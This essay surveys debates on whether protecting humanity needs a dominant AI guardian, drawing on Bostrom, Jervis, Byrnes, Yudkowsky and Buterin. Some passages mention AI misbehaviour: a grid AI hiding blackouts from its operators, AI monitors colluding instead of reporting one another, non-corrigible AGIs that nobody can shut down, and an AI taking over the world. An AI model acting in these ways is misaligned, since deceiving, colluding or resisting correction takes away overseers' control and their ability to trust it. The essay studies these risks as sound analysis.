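# The offense-defense balance and whether protecting humanity requires a dominant AI

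## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to become far more capable than any person or institution is today, and they disagree about how humanity could stay safe among such systems. The disagreement is easiest to follow through the example of an AI whose task is to keep humanity alive and able to change its mind, so that people can still repeal their laws, abandon their plans, and choose differently in a hundred years. Some think an AI could do this only by becoming stronger than everyone else combined, because they expect advanced technology to make attack much easier than defense. Others think it would be enough for many different groups to have good defenses, or that several powers could share a limited job of enforcement. Much of the argument depends on the offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war that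 compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender spends.

### Two ways of losing options

The most obvious way for humanity to lose its options is an attack that nobody stops. An engineered pandemic or a war with new weapons could kill everyone or leave too few survivors to have many choices, even if nobody wanted that outcome. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed arms races first among the problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. Each power arms because the others do, and the race is costly even if no war follows. He also listed the possibility that one state or small group could use its own technological breakthrough to harm or rob the rest.

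Humanity could also lose its options to a protector that nobody can remove. Bostrom reasoned that when a single state is badly governed today, competitors overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology enters, and the example of better-run neighbors encourages reform or revolt. A bad world government would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom thought it might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

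AI could make that kind of permanence easier to achieve. Every past regime has depended on human supporters whose loyalty might waver, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily. The paper also considers technologies that would let people shape the preferences of later generations, which might leave no one who wanted change.

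Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other, because much of what would let a protector stop every attack (watching everyone, acting before attackers do, being too strong to resist) would also make the protector hard to remove.

### The guardian and its rivals

A guardian is an AI system, or an institution that relies on one, whose task is to protect humanity's survival and its ability to choose its future. An international agency that used an AI to find and stop the production of pandemic pathogens would be a guardian, and so would an AI that governed the planet on humanity's behalf.

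An AI is aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. For example, a power-grid AI is misaligned if it hides blackouts from its operators because clean records earned it high scores in training. The people an AI serves may be a small part of humanity, so a guardian AI perfectly aligned with one government could still threaten everyone else.

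A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined, and an AI that holds one is dominant. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether a lead is large enough depends on the rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on a website of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The usual example of such an advantage is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. When KatjaGrace (2014) opened Bostrom's chapter to discussion in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader offered the conquest as a clear case, saying that a few hundred men had twice defeated millions. Others replied that imported disease and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. A later commenter answered that an AI could find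 human allies too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the race to build AI that far surpasses people, holds that such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly distinguishes a sweeping advantage from a "strategic monopoly". A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would confer a sweeping advantage but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Only a strategic monopoly, which would leave rivals with no such recourse, meets the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, so a leader can be well ahead and dangerous without being dominant.

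Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent any challenge to itself and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic that no state could defeat or leave would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A singleton need not be uniform or intrusive. Bostrom imagined a machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice from day to day.

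A singleton is a kind of world order, which makes it different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead over rivals. An agency might have such a lead and choose not to use it. A singleton could also form without anyone in the lead, if every sufficiently advanced culture came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread whose followers favored one another and enforced compliance.

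A multipolar world has several powers or AI systems of comparable strength. Today's world, with its several nuclear-armed states, is an example. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually replace it, though he called the question open.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. A regime would be locked in if its AI police kept enforcing its founder's doctrine long after the founder's death and nobody could switch them off. Lock-in is stronger than path dependence, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes as the way past decisions channel later ones. For example, the early choice between publishing AI models and keeping them on a company's servers already shapes what developers build, but later developers can still choose differently.

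### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance began as an attempt to explain why states that want only to be left alone still arm and fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) started from the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat to them. They tended to overlook that their own fleet had always been able to threaten German colonies and trade.

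Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. By advantage he meant whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. When defense has the advantage, a state can restore its safety after a neighbor's buildup by adding a smaller force, the next response is smaller again, and the arms race dies down. If the advantage is large enough, states of similar size cannot conquer each other, and the lack of a world government no longer matters very much. When offense has the advantage, expansion may be the only way to be safe, and peaceful states have to behave like aggressors.

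In the dispute about AI, some people trust dispersed defenses and hope for a world like Jervis's defensive one, where no one needs to rule to be safe. Others think a guardian must be dominant and expect a world like his offensive one.

The relation between offensive advantage and welfare may be less simple than Jervis supposed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. As offense gains, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they are worse off in the middle of the range than when offense has a large advantage.

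Theorists need a more numerical measure to compare one kind of conflict with another. Jervis had asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its enemy spends on attack. Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, turned this question into a ratio. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes his example: if a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that invests $1 million and stays on the defensive, the balance is 3:1. On this definition, a high ratio favors the defender.

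A kind of conflict is defense-dominant when defending is much cheaper than attacking, and offense-dominant when the reverse is true. If attacking costs three times as much as defending (3:1), a defender can hold out with a little over a third of the attacker's budget. If defending costs three times as much as attacking (1:3), the defender needs more than three times the attacker's budget, so a guardian would have to be very large.

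Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, conceded that the balance probably cannot be measured directly, but he offered a thought experiment about how one might do it at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any conventional forces available at market prices. The attacking commander's budget rises from one exercise to the next until the attack succeeds in, say, 90 percent of trials, and the final budget gives the balance for that year. Lynn-Jones also set out critics' objections that many weapons serve both offense and defense, that governments misjudge the balance, and that attempts to predict the frequency of wars from it have failed. He found many of the standard objections unpersuasive but concluded that scholars should stop looking for a single definition.

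Garfinkel and Dafoe take a similar view and prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also build a formal model in which the balance shifts as both sides spend more. The form of conflict matters for a guardian because computer intrusion, engineered disease and drone attack may each have their own balance, and a favorable balance in two of them does little to protect humanity if the third can kill everyone.

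First-strike advantage is separate from the offense-defense balance, though people often treat it as part of the balance. It is the advantage of attacking over waiting, given the forces both sides already have. Jervis treated it as a second aspect of the balance, but later theorists argued for separating the two, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do so. Moving early can bring a lasting gain even when defense is strong. In the First World War, Germany seized French territory at the start, and the strength of the defense then made it very hard for France and Britain to push the Germans out. Cost mostly affects how heavily rivals arm over the years, while first-strike advantage affects what they do in a crisis, and so how long a guardian could safely deliberate before acting.

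### Three positions and where they part

Advocates of a dominant guardian hold that only an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could reliably stop every catastrophic attack. They draw on Bostrom's idea of a vulnerable world, where technology will almost certainly cause devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

Advocates of dispersed defense believe that widely shared protective technology, along with AI systems of comparable strength that check one another, would keep humanity safe without a dominant power. Their best-known program is defensive acceleration, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power.

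Advocates of shared enforcement accept that someone must prevent a few activities by force, but they would divide that job among several powers, none able to overpower the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a prominent source for this approach, proposes that rival states deter one another from using AI to seek dominance.

The most basic disagreement is over whether attack or defense has the advantage. If a small group could easily mount an attack that is prohibitively hard to defend against, dispersed defenses will fail against it, however well they work against other attacks. The argument is mostly about technologies that do not exist yet, so each side has to reason from theory and the closest present-day cases.

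A dominant guardian also has to be possible, which depends on how large a leader's lead can grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose holders expect AI to take over AI research, after which even a small lead would keep widening until nobody could catch up. Someone can accept this forecast without thinking that humanity's safety requires a dominant AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt the forecast. Progress may come in steps, none of them decisive, followers may be able to catch up more easily than leaders can advance, and competitors may steal the leading model. If those doubts are right, there might be no AI able to act as guardian, even if advocates of one are correct about the danger.

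Dispersed defense and shared enforcement both rely on AI systems keeping one another in check. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a participant transcribed in KatjaGrace's reading group, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested that humans would probably be unable to monitor minds faster than their own, but that AI systems could monitor each other under a constitution each had an interest in upholding. Such a scheme fails if the monitors all go wrong together. Systems with similar training might share the same flaw, or might find that they gain more by colluding than by reporting one another. Correlated failure means that several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

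A dominant protector could itself be a threat. Jervis noticed a version of this danger among states. A state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than most others is also in a position to exploit them, so its neighbors have reason to worry whatever it intends. With AI, there is also disagreement about whether humans would stay in control of the protector. Holders of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, assume that the operators of a vastly superhuman system could keep it under control. A rival camp expects much the same pace of progress but thinks that humanity would lose control of such a system, and probably die out or be permanently disempowered as a result.

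## The case that only a dominant system can protect humanity

Advocates of a dominant guardian fear that technology will one day make mass destruction so easy that ordinary law enforcement cannot prevent it. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and other writers have made similar arguments about AI in particular. They all conclude that humanity would need very strong enforcement, but the arguments that the enforcer must also be dominant are weaker.

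### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

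He explains what he means by luck with a story about "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the US government had shut down university physics departments, the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery on their own. Confiscating the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been close to impossible. In the optimistic version, bombs ruin many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance,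 with execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features:

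- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

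Easy nukes are only one of four types of vulnerability that he distinguishes:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if each side could have tracked the other's missile submarines and wiped out its whole arsenal in a surprise attack.
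- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each gain from an action that does a little harm, and the harm adds up to devastation. This could have happened if greenhouse gases were on course to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than about 3.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden danger, and even careful people who cooperate well go ahead with it. Physicists made a mistake of this kind in 1954, though a survivable one, when they overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope and a test bomb they had expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15.

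Whether a technology falls under Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two can only partly stabilize it. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, in his view, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can delay the danger, but this isn't a lasting solution if destruction remains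 easier than protection even after technology has matured.

Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from Type 1 technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how deadly such a technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each step up the scale as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only in the narrow range of cases where all of them would have devastated civilization but half of them would not.

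The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means detecting and stopping nearly every dangerous act before anyone carries it out. As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings in real time, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Global governance would also be necessary, because one state that refused to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere, and because domestic policing wouldn't stop states from attacking one another.

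Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is not. He gives a reason for building the Panopticon but leaves the overall judgment to an analysis that would also weigh the risk of tyranny.

### How reliable protection would have to be

If many people could carry out a devastating attack, policing would have to be almost perfect, even if each of them was very unlikely to try. Suppose a million people have the means, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, independently of the others. On average there will be one attempt a year. The chance of a year with no attempts is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

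If attacks are attempted once a year on average and a guardian stops a share *s* of them, the expected number of successful attacks over *T* years is *T* × (1 − *s*), and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*T*(1 − *s*)). A guardian that stops 99 percent of attempts lets through one attack per century on average, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century. One that stops 99.99 percent reduces that chance to about 1 percent.

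| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a success within 100 years | Chance of a success within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% |

A guardian meant to keep humanity's options open for a thousand years needs a failure rate ten times lower than one meant to do so for a century. It might need to be more reliable still, since the figures of a million capable people and one attempt a year were chosen for convenience. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that would be at least 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt, a guardian that stopped 99.99 percent of attempts would still have a 55 percent chance of missing at least one.

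By the same arithmetic, measures other than policing could also lower the risk. Cutting the number of people able to attack from a million to ten thousand would lower it as much as intercepting 99 percent of attempts. Two safeguards that each stop 99 percent of attempts would together stop 99.99 percent if they failed independently. The calculation also counts every successful attack as a catastrophe, which would be wrong if people could contain the damage.

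Bostrom argues that restricting access to materials does not work if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are, and that secrecy fails once other people rediscover the dangerous idea. These arguments are convincing for a weapon as simple as his imaginary bomb. If a weapon required rare materials or unusual skill, access controls could stop most would-be attackers, and a guardian would need to intercept far fewer people.

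### One enforcer or several

Bostrom never argues that strong enforcement requires a single dominant AI. He comes closest when he says that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. His conclusion also allows for powerful multilateral institutions, and the AI in his Panopticon is a tool that sorts video for human officers. He also suggests designing the surveillance so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties.

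The best argument in his paper for a single enforcer is that international agreements can take decades, while governments might have much less warning of a new vulnerability. The Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them both, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. A laboratory could publish a result, and within days someone might post instructions for turning it into a weapon, before governments that had only then begun negotiating could reach an agreement.

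Bostrom grants that one power acting alone may be faster, but adds that this requires an actor already able to impose its will on the rest of the world. The argument from time therefore supports creating the capacity to enforce before an emergency, but it does not show that one power must hold that capacity. An international body that already had inspectors, weapons and the authority to use them might act as quickly as a superpower. A dominant power would still have the advantage if states could never agree to set up such a body, and the history of arms control makes that a serious possibility. But this is a judgment about politics and does not follow from the vulnerable world hypothesis.

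### Good AIs against bad ones

AI could be a black ball in this scheme. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might reward whoever strikes first, and he notes that a race to build superintelligent machines could force a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. But unlike a bomb, AI might also be able to defend against the threat it creates. If misaligned systems got loose, aligned systems of similar ability could perhaps hunt them down, and then no single guardian would be necessary.

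Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones in many scenarios. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The argument begins with four obstacles to defense by good AGIs: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, the defenders may lack resources, and some dangers require preventing bad AGIs from being created.

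An AI that wanted to cause a pandemic would need only one pathogen that worked, while a defending AI would have to prepare for every pathogen that might. The defender's owners might refuse to let it run the power grid or command weapons because they could not be sure it was aligned. It would also be limited to the computers they gave it, while a rogue system could steal more. No defender could help if a rogue AI's first visible act killed everyone.

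Byrnes then argues that familiar remedies, such as better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society, are unlikely to remove these obstacles, which leaves three extreme measures. Someone could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI. People could build and rely for protection on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that their makers could no longer correct them or shut them down. Or the world could build an enormous system of defenses against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe. In the abstract, Byrnes rates the chances of these measures as low, partly because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build and partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively.

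*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry about trust. A defensive AI that does what its operators want must also obey the law, because the operators are liable for what it does. It might therefore not be allowed to break into the computers where a rogue AI was running. Breaking the law anyway could cause a public backlash, and the more powerful the AI, the larger the backlash would be. The essay imagines a backlash so large that the AI would have to take over the world before it could act even slightly outside the law. This is an unusually direct argument that defense requires dominance, but it assumes the law won't change. Governments already authorize police and soldiers to do things that are illegal for everyone else, and they could do the same for a defensive AI.

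In Byrnes's argument, dominance appears only at the last step, as one of several possibilities. A coalition of states could forcibly prevent AGI without having one, and many countries could share in running a worldwide system of defenses. The friendly AGI that nobody can shut down comes closest to a dominant guardian, but how strong it would have to be depends on the offense-defense balance. If rogue systems controlled 1 percent of the world's computing power and defending took three times as much computing power as attacking, the defender would need about 3 percent. If defending took a hundred times as much, the defender would need all the computing power in the world. So Byrnes's obstacles support a dominant AI only if defending takes vastly more resources than attacking, or if stopping rogue systems means controlling everyone who might build one.

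### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) takes the second of these routes. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on AI alignment, and believes that a misaligned AGI would probably kill everyone. He therefore asks what the first careful developer would have to do to stop anyone else from building one.

Yudkowsky's answer is a pivotal act. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict so that researchers cannot stretch it to cover their existing work. Curing cancer would not qualify, because dangerous AI would be just as likely afterwards. Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly for a single large action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents other people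 from building an AGI that destroys the world.

The argument begins with the spread of technology. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the leading developers held back, they would only delay someone else going ahead.

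A safe but weak AI is therefore not enough. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is also safe but would not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The leading developers have to use their AI for something big while few others have one. Yudkowsky's standard example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the world's graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how much power an adequate act would take, not as a recommendation.

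He also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. If people could stop all dangerous AI development without a powerful AI, they could do so today, but their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that could overcome those opponents would have to do things that people could not work out for themselves, which would make it dangerous if it were misaligned. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only if its design keeps it from melting down. The developers also could not practice, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

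Near the beginning of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky moves from strong enforcement to a powerful AI after setting aside the possibility that everyone shows restraint at once. He allows one exception, saying the time limit would disappear if progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He considers this far from the actual state of cooperation, and points out that people who openly disdain safety concerns run some of the large AI laboratories. Since then, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the institute he co-founded, have proposed something close to his exception in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with extensive verification because the parties do not trust each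 other. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If it did, governments could do the job of a pivotal act, and no AI would have to overpower anyone.

If no such agreement is possible, Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger. An AI that could destroy every advanced chip while governments and companies tried to protect them would have a decisive strategic advantage, at least while it was doing so, but it would not have to rule afterwards. Arbital's examples of pivotal acts include making some people significantly more intelligent than anyone is now, running simulated human researchers at closer to an AI's speed so that they have time to solve alignment, and building a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a while.

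But a temporary act has to lead to lasting protection. If an AI burned all the GPUs and then shut itself down, companies could build new ones, and the danger would return within years. People would have to use the interval to make AI safe or agree on lasting controls. Otherwise, a guardian with lasting power would have to keep enforcing the ban. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to seeking it through one act by one agent.

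### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in the technology world believed guns, germs, computer hacking and the like were letting small groups do more and more damage, but said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a historical index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

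This is evidence against the idea that the world is already moving toward easy nukes. It has less bearing on wars between states, where the same index shows an enormous increase. It also cannot rule out a sudden jump like the one nuclear weapons brought. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and still insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

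Nielsen, a scientist who has also written about risks from AI, responds to a more general argument for optimism. If there were a very easy way to cause a catastrophe, it seems that one would already have happened by chance, and nobody would be here to discuss it. He answers that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire would be practically unknown, and people might consider it impossible. But once they understood enough chemistry, one person with a little oxygen and a strong spark might be able to set the planet's surface alight. He has not done the detailed calculations, so the example illustrates his argument but does not prove it.

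Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach a technology that makes its extinction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing and governance. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses and doubts that either can be tested in the usual way, because they concern all the technologies that could ever exist. He also stresses that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, and a fire does less harm in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant buildings. Defenders therefore have more options than the urn metaphor suggests, because they can make a technology less dangerous by changing the world around it.

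Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is reluctant to accept the Panopticon. He suggests looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. He thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, so building one trustworthy monitoring system may be more realistic than making sure that every AI is safe. Such a system would have a monopoly on surveillance, which is much less power than a decisive strategic advantage.

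Hanson also objected to Bostrom's method. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and Hanson thinks unlikely disasters are a similarly poor basis for policy. For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, he argued, there may be another that would justify less, and Bostrom had looked harder for new benefits of governance than for new dangers. In the published paper, Bostrom names several dangers, including the permanently bad world government he had warned of in 2005, and says that giving them little space does not mean he thinks they are weak. That fairly describes his aim, but Hanson's objection still applies to anyone who uses the paper as a complete argument for a dominant guardian.

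### Whether inventions are random draws

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom turns to surveillance too quickly because he treats invention as essentially random. People usually have some idea of what they are trying to invent. Ćirković would first have researchers map which technologies depend on which others, so that they could identify dangerous branches of technology before anybody reaches them.

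Bostrom partly anticipated this. He suggests imagining balls whose textures give a clue to their color, or balls tied together so that drawing one pulls out others. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and admits that mapping could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom recommends. With a good map, a guardian could watch a few laboratories instead of everyone, but someone would still have to use enforcement to keep people off the dangerous branches. The map could also help an attacker find those branches.

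Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but even a moderate effect would matter in the calculation above. If a dominant guardian's harsh surveillance made people ten times as likely to attempt an attack, stopping 99.9 percent of attempts would protect humanity no better than stopping 99 percent did before.

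### Antidotes instead of enforcement

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that the urn contains black balls but disputes the remedy. It argues that one technology can be an antidote to another. Cheap, effective vaccines could protect people from an engineered pathogen, and people would have less to fear from bombs if they lived far apart. If every black ball has an antidote, having many people invent many things at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or soon after it. Faster progress would also shorten any period in which a danger exists without its antidote.

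The essay adds that a global surveillance state would itself be dangerous. To do its job it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back technologies that might empower its rivals, and develop terrible weapons for itself. It also might not solve the world's coordination problems even if it could. For example, existing governments could stop subsidizing fossil fuels, but many have not.

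One commenter replied that this was reasonable but did not really contradict Bostrom, since some black balls would cause devastation unless something like mass surveillance prevented their use. The author answered that the essay assumes such balls exist, and that Bostrom explicitly says a general ability to deal with them would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Both are partly right. Bostrom does say this, but he is describing what complete protection would take, and he suggests starting with partial measures such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

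The remaining disagreement is about antidotes. The essay's case for faster progress works only if nearly every dangerous invention has one that arrives in time. Bostrom's case for policing is strongest where no antidote exists, or where the first use of a weapon kills too many people for a later antidote to matter. If a pathogen spread worldwide before anyone noticed it, even a very fast vaccine program might come too late, but air filters and protective equipment that people already had could still save them.

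## The case that widely spread defenses are enough

Vitalik Buterin originally argued for dispersed defense as a general philosophy of technology, and later used the argument to answer forecasts of an AI takeover.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. But he argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit will not choose the safest direction on their own. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

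He also worried that too many plans for handling the most dangerous technologies give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope that the group uses it wisely. He ran polls asking whether people would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay on three platforms and with three different candidates for the monopolist. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not a random sample, but the result suggests that few of them would support a dominant guardian.

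Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in which the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential progress. He sorts the defenses he wants into four kinds:

- Large-scale physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. He expects that breakdown to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Satellite internet and local solar power would both help.
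- Biological defense includes air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, cheap tests, and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Cyber defense includes hardened operating systems, security chips in phones, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- Information defense deals with scams, misinformation and manipulation, where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. His favorite example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

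Weapons are hard to place in this scheme, even when a country uses them to defend itself. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin warned that someone might start working on military technology to help Ukraine and find it used a year later in a completely different war. Air filters and vaccines are much harder to use against anyone.

### Why protection should also spread power

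Buterin thinks that strong defense and dispersed power depend on each other. In the same interview he contrasted Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free when it was surrounded by Nazi-controlled territory, with the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered. This is close to Jervis's view of how the offense-defense balance shapes relations between states, but Buterin also applies it to government within states.

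In *d/acc* (2025), a review of the idea's first year, Buterin warned against pursuing only half of the program. He argued that people who spread power without improving defense remain exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who offers protection and then keeps control permanently. Those who only improve defense, in his view, depend on a central authority that is often itself the source of risk. He gives the example of Covid, which may have come from research that several governments funded to make viruses more dangerous so that scientists could study them. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

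The origin of Covid is still in dispute, and Buterin says only that the research may have been responsible. His second example is stronger, because it shows how one authority's mistake can affect everyone who relies on it. A dominant guardian that misjudged a threat could do the same on a larger scale, with no independent body left to correct it. Buterin therefore wants technology that keeps people safe whether or not the people or AIs in charge are good. In the conversation *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) call systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom "sanctuary technology".

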